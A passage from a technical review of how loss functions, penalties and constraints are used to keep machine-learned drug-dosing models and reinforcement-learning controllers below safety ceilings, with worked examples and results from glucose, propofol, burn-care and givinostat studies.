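At w = 19, 62% of patients fall below 400 and so receive too little drug. Estimating clearance more precisely would help far more than changing the weight. If blood samples halved the uncertainty about clearance to 15%, the same weight would still leave 5% of patients above the ceiling, but only about 14% would fall below 400.

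The formula p = 1/(1 + w) depends on three assumptions: the training patients resemble future ones, training reaches the minimum, and the model is flexible enough to use its inputs well. With a flexible enough model, the 5% applies separately to each group of patients with the same inputs, but with a cruder one it may hold only for the population as a whole.

B also has to be based on the concentration ceiling. If a developer trains a network to reproduce the doses that clinicians gave, with a weight of 19 on errors above those doses, the network will recommend more than the clinician did in 5% of cases. That percentage doesn't measure how many patients exceed a safe concentration.

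The effect of w also depends on the scale on which the loss measures error. If the loss in the example above measures the error in AUC instead of the error in dose, the same weight of 19 leaves 2.6% of patients above the ceiling. An extra milligram raises the AUC most in patients who clear the drug slowly, and these are the patients above the ceiling, so the effective weight on overdoses is greater than w. If the loss uses the logarithm of the AUC, 5% of patients are above the ceiling again.

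Squaring the errors changes the result in the other direction. At the minimum of a weighted squared loss, w times the average overdose equals the average underdose, with both averages taken over all patients. The share of patients who exceed the ceiling depends on how the errors are distributed. If B follows a normal distribution, w = 19 leaves about 13% above the ceiling, and reaching 5% takes a weight of about 80. A weight of 2 would reduce the exceedance probability only from 50% to 39%. *MBQG-Net*, a model that predicts the remaining life of aircraft engines, doubles the squared error for overestimates, and its developers describe the ratio as a rule of thumb, not a measured cost.

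Another option is to add a fixed penalty for each overdose, whatever its size. This targets the exceedance probability directly, but the loss changes only when a patient's concentration crosses the ceiling, so it provides no useful gradient for training a neural network. A model with only a few thresholds to set can be trained without gradients. *A simple and interpretable method to predict head and neck offline adaptation*, which predicts when a radiotherapy plan needs revising, penalises late warnings more than early ones and adds a fixed penalty for each missed case.

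### Penalties that begin at the ceiling

Instead of reweighting the whole loss, a developer can keep the squared error around the target C* and add a penalty, with weight λ, above the ceiling L:

(C − C*)² + λ·max(0, C − L)².

Programmers call max(0, C − L) a hinge, because its graph is flat up to L and bends upwards after that. The penalty matters only when a patient's target concentration is above the ceiling, or when the model can't predict the patient's concentration exactly.

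If treating an infection requires a concentration of C* = 6 mg/L, the ceiling is L = 5 mg/L, and λ = 10, then the slope of the loss above the ceiling is 2(C − 6) + 20(C − 5). Setting it to zero gives C = 112/22 = 5.09 mg/L, slightly over the limit. In general, the overshoot is (C* − L)/(1 + λ). It shrinks as λ grows but never disappears, because a squared penalty has zero slope at the ceiling, so a small excess adds almost nothing to the penalty.

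An absolute-value penalty, λ·max(0, C − L), has slope λ whenever C is above the ceiling L. At the 5 mg/L ceiling, moving closer to the target reduces the squared error at a rate of 2 per mg/L. If λ is at least 2, the penalty offsets that reduction and the minimum is at exactly 5 mg/L. If λ is 1, the minimum is at 5.5 mg/L. The smallest λ that keeps the minimum at the ceiling is 2(C* − L), so it is larger for patients whose target C* is further above the ceiling. It also depends on the units, so a developer who switches from mg/L to µg/L has to multiply λ by 1,000 to get the same result.

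These calculations assume that the dose determines the concentration exactly. When patients vary, the absolute-value penalty is no longer exact. If the target stays at 6 mg/L and the ceiling at 5 mg/L, but the concentration varies by 30% among patients who receive the same dose, minimising the average loss with λ = 2 leaves 43% of patients above the ceiling. The share falls to 21% with λ = 10 and 3% with λ = 100, but at λ = 100 the typical patient's concentration is only 2.8 mg/L, less than half the target. A developer who chose λ from the single-patient calculation would badly underestimate the risk.

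### Log barriers and rising multipliers

A log barrier acts before the concentration reaches the ceiling. Its basic form is

−(1/τ)·ln(L − C),

where τ now stands for the strictness of the barrier and has nothing to do with the τ of the pinball loss. The cost rises without limit as C approaches L from below. Above L the logarithm does not exist, so training has to start from doses that are already safe and must never step over the line.

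*PILL-CoDe*, by Padhy, Chandrasekhar and Mirzendehdel, avoids this difficulty by replacing the logarithm with a straight line very close to the limit and everywhere beyond it. The line joins the logarithm smoothly. Its slope, τ, starts at 3 and grows by 4% at every step, reaching about 150 after 100 steps. The method designs pills that release a drug on a chosen schedule, and its constraints concern the pill's ingredients, not the concentration in a patient.

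For the patient with a target of 6 and a ceiling of 5, this barrier would put the best concentration at 4.85 mg/L when τ is 3 and at 4.997 mg/L when τ is 150. As τ increases, the best concentration approaches the ceiling from below, whereas with a squared penalty it approaches from above. This again assumes that the patient's concentration is known. With many patients, the basic barrier keeps every training patient below the ceiling but does not guarantee this for new ones. The straight-line version can leave even training patients above the ceiling.

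With a multiplier, the developer does not have to fix the penalty weight in advance. Training begins with a small weight µ on the violation C − L, and after each round the program updates it:

µ ← max(0, µ + ρ·(C − L)).

The weight µ rises while the concentration is above the ceiling and falls when it is below. The step size ρ sets how fast the weight changes. In the example, the best concentration for a given µ is 6 − µ/2. With ρ = 1, µ goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the concentration falls from 6 to 5.5, 5.25 and 5.125. The weight settles at 2, the value at which the absolute-value penalty became exact, without the developer having to calculate it.

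If the step size ρ is too large, the updates never settle. With ρ at 5, the first update raises µ to 5 and the concentration drops to 3.5. The second update returns µ to zero, the concentration rises back to 6, and the cycle repeats.

For a whole population, the program can compare the share of patients above the ceiling with the tolerated probability α and raise µ while the share is too high. The developer then chooses a probability instead of a weight, which is easier to discuss with clinicians. Because the share itself has no useful slope, the penalty that µ multiplies is usually a hinge or another smooth substitute. The measured share is also noisy, so the program should average it over many batches before changing µ. In a batch of 64 patients with a true exceedance probability of 5%, the observed share typically falls between 2% and 8%. Developers use similar multipliers for controllers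 that learn by trial and error.

### What happened in glucose prediction

Researchers have tested losses of this kind most thoroughly in diabetes, on models that predict blood glucose. These models do not choose insulin doses, but overestimating low glucose can lead to an overdose. Insulin lowers glucose, so if a patient's glucose is about to fall to 60 mg/dL and the model predicts 90, the patient or pump may continue giving insulin that should have been stopped.

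Del Favero, Facchinetti and Cobelli (2012), in *A Glucose-Specific Metric to Assess Predictors and Identify Models*, built this into the squared error. Their loss multiplies each squared error by a penalty factor:

average of (g − ĝ)² · Pen(g, ĝ),

where g is the true glucose and ĝ the prediction. The factor is larger when the model overestimates low glucose or underestimates high glucose. When they compared two sets of predictions, the ordinary squared error favoured the more dangerous set and the new loss favoured the safer one. Models fitted with the new loss were also more accurate at high and low glucose.

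Martinsson, Schliep and colleagues (2019) ran the first test with a neural network. In *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, they used a loss of this type to train a network on data from six people with type 1 diabetes. To their surprise, they saw no improvement. They did not publish the figures, and they cautioned that a wider search of settings might change the result. The network's errors were largest at the peaks and troughs of glucose, which they suggested were too rare in the data.

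De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020) had more success in *Integration of Clinical Criteria into the Training of Deep Models*, and they measured the trade-off. Their loss also penalises errors in the predicted rate of change. It gives dangerous errors at low glucose a weight of 10 and has a separate weight for predictions that are already clinically acceptable. Lowering that second weight makes dangerous errors a larger share of the loss. The table shows their results for six people with type 1 diabetes, 30 minutes ahead, after light smoothing of the predictions.

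| Training loss | Clinically accurate predictions | Typical error (RMSE, mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared error | 82.1% | 20.4 |
| Clinical loss, full weight on acceptable predictions | 87.6% | 21.8 |
| Clinical loss, weight lowered in steps | 88.7% | 23.5 |
| Clinical loss, no weight on acceptable predictions | 90.5% | 47.8 |

The first step gained more than five percentage points for a small loss of accuracy. The last gained less than two points and doubled the typical error, which made the network much less accurate than a forecast that glucose would stay the same. De Bois and colleagues therefore lower the weight by a tenth at a time and stop when the model meets the clinical criteria or becomes less accurate than that forecast.

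The evidence is less clear at low glucose, where the danger is greatest. In six people with type 2 diabetes, the clinical loss raised the share of accurate predictions at low glucose from 41% to 65%. But support vector regression, an older method, reached 69% without any special loss, so changing the type of model might have helped as much as changing the loss. The results also varied widely between patients, with standard deviations of 25 to 34 percentage points.

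In *Glycemic-Aware and Architecture-Agnostic Training Framework for Blood Glucose Forecasting*, Khamesian, Arefeen and colleagues (2025) report a larger improvement. They calculate the average absolute error separately for low, normal and high glucose, then add the three with different weights. On data from 37 people, the share of predictions that dangerously missed high or low glucose fell from 2.32% to 1.12% in one type of network. The typical error also fell, from 30.8 to 23.2 mg/dL, without the trade-off that De Bois and colleagues found. The method also adds inputs, such as a long-run average of the patient's glucose, and these may account for part of the gain.

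Low glucose received an average weight of 3.29, against 1 for normal glucose. These weights apply to errors already averaged within each range, so the weight of a single reading also depends on how many readings fall in its range. If 3% of readings were low and 65% normal, a single low reading would count about 71 times as much as a normal one. At low glucose, predicting 20 mg/dL too much is also penalised as heavily as predicting 20 mg/dL too little, although only the overestimate encourages an overdose.

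### Weighted losses in dosing models

Learned dosing models have rarely used these methods. Training losses that penalise an overdose more than an equal underdose are hard to find among models from 2025 and 2026, and the levodopa, ceftaroline and propofol models all penalise the two equally.

The idea does appear in related work on early cancer trials, where *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025) proposes a rule for deciding which dose to test next. The rule favours doses whose safety is still uncertain. Let p be the estimated probability that a dose is acceptably safe. A dose with p = 0.6 and a higher one with p = 0.4 are equally uncertain, so a symmetric rule scores both at 0.4. The design multiplies this score by pʳ. With r = 1, the lower dose scores 0.24 and the higher one 0.16, so the trial tests the lower dose first. The design uses this weight to choose doses, not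 to train a model.

In *IDoser*, Correa, Cerquides and colleagues (2024) trained a dosing rule on a loss based on clinical results. The drug was follicle-stimulating hormone, which fertility clinics give so that the ovaries produce several eggs at once. Clinics usually aim for 10 to 15 mature eggs, because fewer reduce the chance of pregnancy and more raise the risk of a dangerous overreaction. The loss compares each proposed dose with the dose the patient actually received and the number of eggs that followed. It relies on the assumption that a higher dose never produces fewer eggs, so if a patient produced too many, a still higher dose would have been a mistake.

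The rule achieved a net improvement of up to 32% over clinical practice. However, Correa and colleagues scored the rule with the same loss they used to train it, so this figure measures how much better the rule met its training criteria than clinicians did, not whether patients did better.

### Too much caution, too few overdoses

A heavy penalty can make a model avoid overdoses by recommending doses too low to be effective. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* reports that a severe toxicity penalty led to low doses and poor response rates in a reinforcement-learning controller until the researchers softened it. The exceedance probability alone doesn't reveal this problem, since a dose of zero never exceeds the limit, so developers also need to report target attainment.

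Rare overdoses in the training data cause a different problem. With a weight of 19, the best dose depends on the 5% of patients who are most vulnerable to the drug. Frasca and colleagues trained on 46 dosing events, and 5% of that is about two, so adding or removing one unusual child could change the recommendation considerably. Fauvel and colleagues trained on 16,000 virtual patients, and 5% of that is 800.

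Hospital records contain few overdoses because clinicians work to prevent them. Correa and colleagues point out that clinicians give similar doses to similar patients, so for some groups the records contain no data in certain dose ranges, and giving unusual doses to fill the gaps would be unethical. A penalty cannot correct a model's behaviour at doses for which the data contain no patient responses.

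Virtual patients remove the shortage but make the result depend on the population model. Suppose a developer simulates 30% variation in clearance and chooses a dose that puts 5% of the virtual patients above the ceiling. If clearance in real patients varies by 40%, the same dose puts 11% of them above it. Simulating more patients would not reveal the error, because their clearance would also vary by 30%.

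Some developers repeat rare cases in the training data so that the network trains on them more often. If every overdose case appears twice, its effective weight in the penalty doubles, so a nominal w of 19 has the effect of 38. The developer then has to divide w by the same factor to keep the intended exceedance probability.

Rare events also make training unstable. If 2% of patients exceed the ceiling, about a quarter of batches of 64 patients contain no overdose, so the penalty has no effect on those steps. In a batch with one overdose, that patient's penalty, multiplied by a λ of 1,000, can outweigh the loss from the other 63 patients. The network's doses then fall sharply and gradually rise again.

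A large λ makes training difficult even for a single patient. With the squared penalty, plain gradient descent converges only if its step size is below 1/(1 + λ), which is about 0.09 for λ = 10 and 0.001 for λ = 1,000. Such small steps make progress very slow wherever the concentration is already safe. Padhy and colleagues raise the penalty gradually, which lets the model learn the basic task first. They also cap the size of each gradient so that no single step can change the design too much. De Bois and colleagues first train their network on ordinary squared error, then restart from that network each time they change the weights. When they continued from the previous round instead, training got stuck.

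### Choosing the weight

A weight can be set by clinical judgement, through the tolerated probability of exceeding the limit, or by searching for the value that performs best on held-out data. The result of a search depends heavily on how performance is measured and on the number of cases. Khamesian and colleagues searched for weights for each of 12 patients using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates. The algorithm selected the weights that gave the lowest typical error, so they do not represent the relative harm of high and low glucose.

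The weights also varied in ways that are hard to explain medically. For one patient, the search produced a low-glucose weight of 1.17 with one type of network and 6.01 with another, although the patient's risk of low glucose was the same. Part of the difference is probably due to chance, because low readings were sparse. Khamesian and colleagues used the average weights across patients for their final test, which reduces the effect of chance, and they suggest that future searches measure clinical risk directly.

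A developer can set the weight w from the tolerated probability, then measure the exceedance probability and target attainment in patients who were not used to train the model or choose w. This check needs more patients than small studies usually have. If none of 12 test patients exceeds the ceiling, the true exceedance probability could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that it is below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 test patients with no exceedances.

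## Penalties and constraints for controllers that learn by trial

For a controller that learns by trial, developers include a penalty for overdoses in the reward, which is summed over the whole treatment. The controller can therefore learn to overdose a patient briefly if the extra reward at later steps outweighs the penalty.

With s for the patient's state, a for the action (the dose) and r for the reward at each step t, training searches for a policy, a rule that turns states into actions, with the highest expected return

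E[ Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Trial and error on real patients would be dangerous, so developers use virtual patients or records of past treatment.

### Three rewards for propofol

The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* found six studies that used reinforcement learning to dose propofol. Several early controllers looked up each dose in a table with one entry per patient state. Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a small neural network.

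They trained it on virtual patients with three compartments and an effect site. The model converts the effect-site concentration Ce into a level of unconsciousness y, which runs from 0 (conscious) to 1 (brain death):

y = Ceʰ / (C₅₀ʰ + Ceʰ).

C₅₀ is the concentration at which y is 0.5, and h sets how steeply y rises. Every five seconds the controller either infused 8.35 mg or gave nothing. It based the choice on four inputs: the gap between measured and target y, the recent change in y, the target itself, and a forecast of how the effect-site concentration would change over the next 30 seconds without more drug. The reward for a simulated operation was

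−Σ |y* − y|,

the total distance from the target y*. The researchers ran 16 operations on one virtual patient, kept the best 30%, and adjusted the network to make the actions in those runs more likely. Then they drew a new patient and repeated the process.

On 1,000 simulated test cases, the learned controller's typical error was 1.7% of the target, compared with 3.4% for a PID controller, a standard feedback formula that responds to the size, history and rate of change of the error. The learned controller was at least 5% off target 6.0% of the time, and the PID controller 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the learned controller, because Schamberg and colleagues tuned the PID controller on a single typical patient and trained their own on many.

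This reward has no term for dose or concentration. In the virtual patients C₅₀ ranged from 2 to 6 mg/L, so a controller that held y at exactly 0.5 would produce an effect-site concentration of 2 mg/L in one patient and 6 mg/L in another. At a target of 0.75 and h = 5, the most resistant patient would need 7.5 mg/L. The controller would earn the maximum reward in all of these cases, even if the concentration exceeded the developer's intended limit.

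In 2022 the group compared three rewards. Schamberg, Badgeley and colleagues, in *Continuous action deep reinforcement learning for propofol dosing during general anesthesia*, trained a controller that could choose any infusion rate. One version had no penalty, one had a penalty for overdosing only, and one had a penalty on every dose. A simple way to write such rewards is

- no penalty: −|y − y*|
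- overdose penalty: −|y − y*| − λ·max(0, y − y*)
- dose penalty: −|y − y*| − λ·a

with λ the penalty weight. According to MIT News' *Research advances technology of AI assistance for anesthesiologists*, the version without a penalty sometimes gave too much propofol and the version with an overdose penalty sometimes gave too little. The dose penalty worked best and also made the controller learn faster.

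Underdosing is expected when the loss penalises errors in one direction more than the other. With λ = 1 in the simple form above, being too deep is penalised twice as heavily as being too light, so a controller that cannot hit the target exactly does best by keeping the patient too light two-thirds of the time. A small dose penalty need not shift the target. If an extra 1 mg a minute raises y by 0.02 near the target, cutting the infusion by that amount lowers the dose penalty by λ but adds 0.02 to the error, so staying at the target is still best for any λ below 0.02. The penalty then affects only how the controller reaches the target, and favours approaches that use less drug. It discourages adding propofol while earlier doses are still on their way to the brain, which may be why it reduced the error. A large λ would lead to underdosing here too.

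The typical error in simulation was 1.9%, compared with 3.1% for a PID controller. The version with the dose penalty had a median signed error of 1.1%, a measure of whether a controller tends to overshoot or undershoot. The researchers also gave this version data from nine real operations, and its doses were close to the anaesthetists' during the main part of anaesthesia. They acknowledge that they did not optimise it for induction, the first few minutes, when plasma concentration changes fastest. Recorded operations also cannot show how patients would have responded to the controller's own doses.

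### Learning from recorded operations

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning*, trained a propofol controller entirely on records of brain operations at one Chinese hospital. They kept 1,293 of the 6,303 operations, with about 284,000 minute-by-minute entries.

Their method builds on Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from giving dose a in state s and acting well afterwards. With records alone, Q is a guess for any dose that clinicians did not give. Some guesses are too high, and a controller that picks the dose with the highest Q will pick exactly those. An extreme dose can look best because nobody ever tried it. Conservative Q-learning reduces this problem by adding a term to the training loss:

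α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded dose) ],

where the sum runs over all possible doses and α is a weight. Minimising the term lowers the highest estimates and raises those for doses in the records.

Cai and colleagues added a further penalty on the policy. One network predicts the patient's next state after the proposed dose, and another infers which dose a clinician would probably have given between the current state and the predicted one. Training penalises a mismatch between the proposed and inferred doses. The researchers considered it too strict to compare the doses directly, so they compared the networks' internal representations instead. This penalty is a soft limit, and the only hard limit is the highest propofol dose in the data, which could have come from a single unusual patient.

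The reward depends on mean arterial pressure (MAP). It is +1 if the pressure is within 15% of the target, +0.5 if it is within 30% and −1 otherwise, plus a dose penalty of

−(|MAP − MAP*| / MAP*) · a,

where a is the dose as a fraction of the maximum. The penalty appears to work against its stated purpose. Cai and colleagues wanted to save propofol when the pressure was near its target and to avoid excessive caution when it was not. But the formula gives no penalty at the target and the largest penalty far from it. It also treats low pressure, when less propofol would help, the same as high pressure, when the patient may need more.

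The target MAP* is the patient's average MAP over the whole operation, which nobody knows until the operation ends. Neither the state nor the reward includes depth of anaesthesia, so the controller could earn the full reward while the patient is nearly awake.

To compare controllers without treating anyone, Cai and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate each policy's return. They also measured how far each policy's doses were from those the anaesthetists gave.

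| Policy | Estimated return | Average difference from the recorded dose |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists | 59.1 | – |
| Ordinary learning, no protection against untried doses | 43.3 | 78.6% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 66.6 | 8.9% |
| Conservative Q-learning with the policy penalty | 73.1 | 7.9% |

Conservative Q-learning accounted for nearly all of the agreement with clinicians, and the policy penalty added about one percentage point. The final controller used 5% less propofol than the anaesthetists (3.72 against 3.92 mg/kg per hour). The estimated returns are much less certain than the doses, because they come from another network trained on the same kind of records and any fault in the reward also affects them.

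Secondary accounts can make the method sound safer than it is. Zarei and Torgerson (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning*, say that it assigns strongly negative values to infusions above 200 µg/kg a minute, but the original method has no such rule. More broadly, they found that most of the 26 studies they reviewed used simulations or past data and few had reached prospective tests in patients, which is consistent with the propofol controllers described here.

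### Dose limits and deferral in burn patients

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, combined conservative Q-learning with hard limits on the dose. Their controller adjusts propofol and ketamine, another anaesthetic, in burn patients aged 65 or over. They trained it on 614 episodes from two American intensive-care databases. A separate model forecasts inflammation from drug doses, vital signs and laboratory results, and its forecasts feed into the reward:

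2.0·[MAP between 65 and 90 mmHg] − 0.01·(predicted IL-6 exposure over six hours) − 0.005·(propofol rate) − 0.02·(ketamine rate above 10).

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the rates are in µg/kg per minute, and IL-6 is a blood marker of inflammation. The weights imply some surprising trade-offs. If the IL-6 term uses the units of the published results, an average patient's inflammation subtracts about 9.6 points over six hours. Reducing it by a fifth would then raise the score as much as keeping blood pressure in range. Propofol at 100 µg/kg per minute subtracts only 0.5 points.

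After the controller proposes a dose, the system caps propofol at 100 µg/kg per minute and ketamine at 20 µg/kg per minute, and limits how fast either can change. If the forecast is too uncertain, the recent measurements too sparse or the Q estimates too inconsistent, the system withholds the recommendation, lists the missing data and defers to the clinician. This happened at 7.3% of decision steps.

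Yuan and colleagues compared four policies in a simulator learned from the patient data. One imitated clinicians, one followed a fixed protocol, and two used the learned controller, one with the dose limits and one without.

| | Imitation of clinicians | Fixed protocol | Controller without dose limits | Controller with dose limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with MAP 65–90 mmHg | 62.3% | 57.8% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
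| Time with MAP below 65 mmHg | 18.4% | 21.6% | 13.8% | 14.2% |
| Average propofol | 918 mg | 1,024 mg | 756 mg | 807 mg |
| Unsafe actions | 6.8% | 12.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Violations of the dose limits | – | – | 4.2% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row was guaranteed because the system cuts every dose over the limit. Yuan and colleagues partly credit conservative Q-learning for it, but both versions of the controller used that method and only one had the limits. The fall in unsafe actions from 8.1% to 2.1% is more informative, although the option to defer may explain some of it. Doses within the limits can still be unsafe, as the remaining 2.1% shows.

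These limits apply to infusion rates, so the concentration they allow depends on how quickly the patient clears the drug. For a 70 kg patient, the propofol cap is 7 mg a minute. Continuous infusion at that rate would eventually produce 5 mg/L in someone who clears 1.4 L of plasma a minute and 10 mg/L in someone who clears half as much.

### Several markers in one reward

Givinostat is an experimental drug for polycythemia vera, a blood cancer in which the bone marrow makes too many cells. The dose has to lower haematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells) and the platelet and white blood cell counts. Too much drug makes either count dangerously low, so these counts measure both benefit and harm.

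*Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* describes a controller that sets the dose for each 28-day cycle. Its reward has one term per marker, and each term is

10·(level at the end of the cycle) + 7·(share of days in range) + 5·(trend),

with each part scored from 0 to 1. A perfect cycle therefore earns 66 points. In the original design, a severe shortage of platelets or white cells reduced the whole reward to zero. This was the harsh penalty that led to low doses and poor response rates.

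The researchers then removed the zero rule, so a patient with dangerously few platelets could still earn up to 44 points from the other two markers. They compared the revised controller with the protocol planned for the drug's clinical trial, using ten groups of 98 virtual patients. The response rates were similar, at 77% for the controller and 83% for the protocol, but 40% of the controller's patients had at least one episode of severe toxicity, compared with 14% under the protocol. Most episodes came early, because the controller started patients on 150 or 200 mg a day instead of the protocol's 100 mg. When rewards are summed, good results on some markers can offset a dangerous result on another, and good later cycles can offset a toxic first one.

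Yet the harsh penalty worked well when the researchers trained a separate controller for each patient. Of 98 virtual patients, 93% responded and none had severe toxicity. Under the protocol, 79% of the same patients responded and 12% had severe toxicity. The shared controller's difficulty therefore came at least partly from having to choose a starting dose without knowing how sensitive the patient was. The researchers tested each individual controller on the virtual patient it had trained on, with no random error in the measurements, so these results are closer to an upper bound than to what a clinic could expect.

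### From a weight to a constraint

In all of these rewards, the developer has to decide how many points an overdose is worth. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that such weights are hard to choose . Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward and the harm separate. The developer defines a cost c, such as minutes above the safety ceiling, and a budget d, and then solves

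maximise E[ Σ γᵗ·r ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ·c ] ≤ d.

The usual solution, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is to turn the constraint back into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[ Σ γᵗ·r ] − λ·( E[ Σ γᵗ·c ] − d ).

During training, λ rises and falls like the multiplier µ in a training loss, except that it responds to the expected cost. At any moment, the controller is learning from the reward r − λ·c. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the procedure converges to the best policy that meets the constraint, given unlimited data.

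An overdose budget sets the same limit even if the developer rescales the reward or trains on different patients, but a fixed penalty weight would then allow a different number of overdoses.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) report in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that training can be unstable near the limit. They add an incentive to stay away from the limit and a penalty that rises as the controller approaches it. They tested the method on standard control benchmarks, not on patients.

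### Why a limit on the average permits overdoses

Suppose the budget is an average of two minutes per patient above the ceiling. If 95 of 100 patients never exceed the ceiling and five spend 40 minutes above it, the average is two minutes and the controller satisfies the constraint. A controller that took every patient over the ceiling for three minutes would fail, though it might do less harm. The budget still limits how many patients can have long overdoses. If the budget is d minutes, the share of patients who spend at least m minutes above the ceiling is at most d/m. With d = 2, at most 5% can spend 40 minutes or longer there.

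The results in burn patients illustrate that average dose can be a poor guide to safety. The controller without dose limits used less propofol on average than the one with them (756 mg against 807 mg), but it broke the limits 4.2% of the time and took nearly four times as many unsafe actions.

A different cost makes the constraint more useful. If c is 1 the first time a patient passes the ceiling and 0 at all other times, and γ is 1, the expected cost is the exceedance probability. Setting d to 0.05 then allows at most 5% of patients to exceed the ceiling. But once a patient has crossed it, staying there adds no further cost, so the developer needs a second cost for how far or how long the concentration is above the ceiling.

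Discounting can also weaken a constraint. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the controller acts every five seconds, an overdose one hour into the operation counts less than a thousandth as much as the same overdose at the start. A controller could keep the discounted total within the budget and still overdose patients late in a long procedure.

Setting d to zero would in principle turn the average into a guarantee, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. In training, however, λ can then never fall, and it keeps rising as long as the policy has even a small chance of causing an overdose. The growing penalty pushes the controller towards giving no drug.

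The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on an expected cost, limits on a probability, and limits on every state the system passes through. A clinician who asks for a concentration ceiling usually means a limit on the probability of exceeding it or a limit that holds in every state, but the standard algorithms address limits on expected cost.

### Constrained controllers of 2025 and 2026

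In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) require that, with probability at least 1 − α, the patient stays in a safe range at every moment, including between checks, instead of limiting the average. In their example, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), they limit blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. The same reasoning would apply to a drug whose concentration peaks between two blood samples.

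One method adds a margin at each check. The measured concentration plus the largest plausible rise before the next check must stay below the limit, so a longer interval needs a larger margin. The controller also chooses when the next check takes place. To keep the overall risk below α across K checks, each check may carry a risk of at most α/(2K). With α = 5% and eight checks, that is about 0.3%.

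The researchers tested four learning algorithms, each with equal intervals and with intervals that the controller chose. They counted a run as safe if lactate stayed below 8.5 mmol/L after an initial period.

| Algorithm | Safe runs, equal intervals | Safe runs, chosen intervals |
|---|---|---|
| CPO (constrained) | 0.6% | 100% |
| PCPO (constrained) | 4.6% | 99.6% |
| SAC (unconstrained) | 0.0% | 25.8% |
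| TRPO (unconstrained) | 0.2% | 3.2% |

Even the constrained algorithms almost always failed with equal intervals, so using one is no evidence that a controller stays within its limit. With chosen intervals, they almost always succeeded, while the unconstrained algorithms still mostly failed. But the 100% figure comes from 500 runs of a simulator that represents a single patient, and Wang and colleagues replaced the calculated margin with a fixed one in these experiments. The results are good evidence that timing matters but weak evidence about how often other patients would exceed a limit.

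The same group's benchmark, *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), addresses part of this weakness. It builds simulators for individual patients and for groups, then tests group-level controllers on patients whose simulators were not used in training. It covers sepsis and acute low blood pressure and includes constrained versions of two common algorithms. It scores treatment success and safety separately, so frequent violations are visible even when the average result is good.

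*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) limits both the expected safety cost of a policy learned from records and how often that policy may reach combinations of patient state and dose that the records do not cover. Conservative Q-learning mainly discourages unfamiliar doses, but a series of familiar doses can still lead to an unfamiliar state, such as a concentration that no recorded patient reached. The second constraint limits both unfamiliar doses and unfamiliar states. It cannot exclude harmful doses that clinicians often gave, and in the burn study the policy that imitated clinicians took unsafe actions 6.8% of the time. Only the limit on safety cost can exclude those doses, and the developer has to estimate that cost from the same records.

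## Choosing a regimen by criteria in order of priority

Penalties and constraints change what a model learns, but a developer can also leave a trained model unchanged and apply the ceiling afterwards, when a program chooses among candidate regimens. In ordered selection, the program checks safety first and drops any regimen that puts too many patients over the ceiling, even if it treats the other patients well. The method needs no penalty weight, but someone has to set the tolerated probability of exceeding the ceiling and decide which criterion comes first.

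### The procedure step by step

1. List the candidate regimens: the doses, intervals and infusion times that a ward can deliver in practice.
2. Simulate each candidate in a large group of virtual patients who resemble the real one.
3. Discard every candidate whose exceedance probability is above the tolerated level.
4. Rank the remaining candidates by target attainment.
5. If the best candidates tie, choose the one with the lower dose or the simpler schedule.

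The simulation has to cover the whole course of treatment, because the risks of the separate doses do not determine the risk of the course. If each of three doses takes 4% of patients over the ceiling, the share who exceed it at some point in the course can be anywhere from 4%, if the same patients exceed it every time, to 12%, if no patient exceeds it twice. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, prove that this is true of any cost that builds up over several stages, and therefore score each strategy as a whole.

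The program should simulate every candidate regimen on the same virtual patients. Otherwise one regimen may look safer only because its simulation included fewer people with slow clearance. A difference of one percentage point in attainment has little clinical meaning, so the program can treat every regimen within, say, two points of the best one as tied with it.

### A worked example

Suppose three regimens remain on the list after simulation. The last three columns give a weighted score, attainment minus λ times exceedance, for comparison.

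| Regimen | Patients above the ceiling | Patients who attain the target | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 5 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 70% | 68 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 4.5% | 88% | 83.5 | 65.5 | 43 |
| C | 7% | 95% | 88 | 60 | 25 |

A 5% cap on the share of patients over the ceiling excludes C, and B has higher attainment than A. If the developer reverses the order and first requires 90% attainment, only C remains, although it takes 7% of patients over the ceiling.

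The regimen with the highest weighted score is C at λ = 1, B at λ = 5 and A at λ = 10. B scores highest for any λ between 2.8 and 7.2, a range that would be hard to guess from clinical considerations. If B attained the target in 78% of patients instead of 88%, it would still be chosen under the 5% cap, but no λ would give it the highest score.

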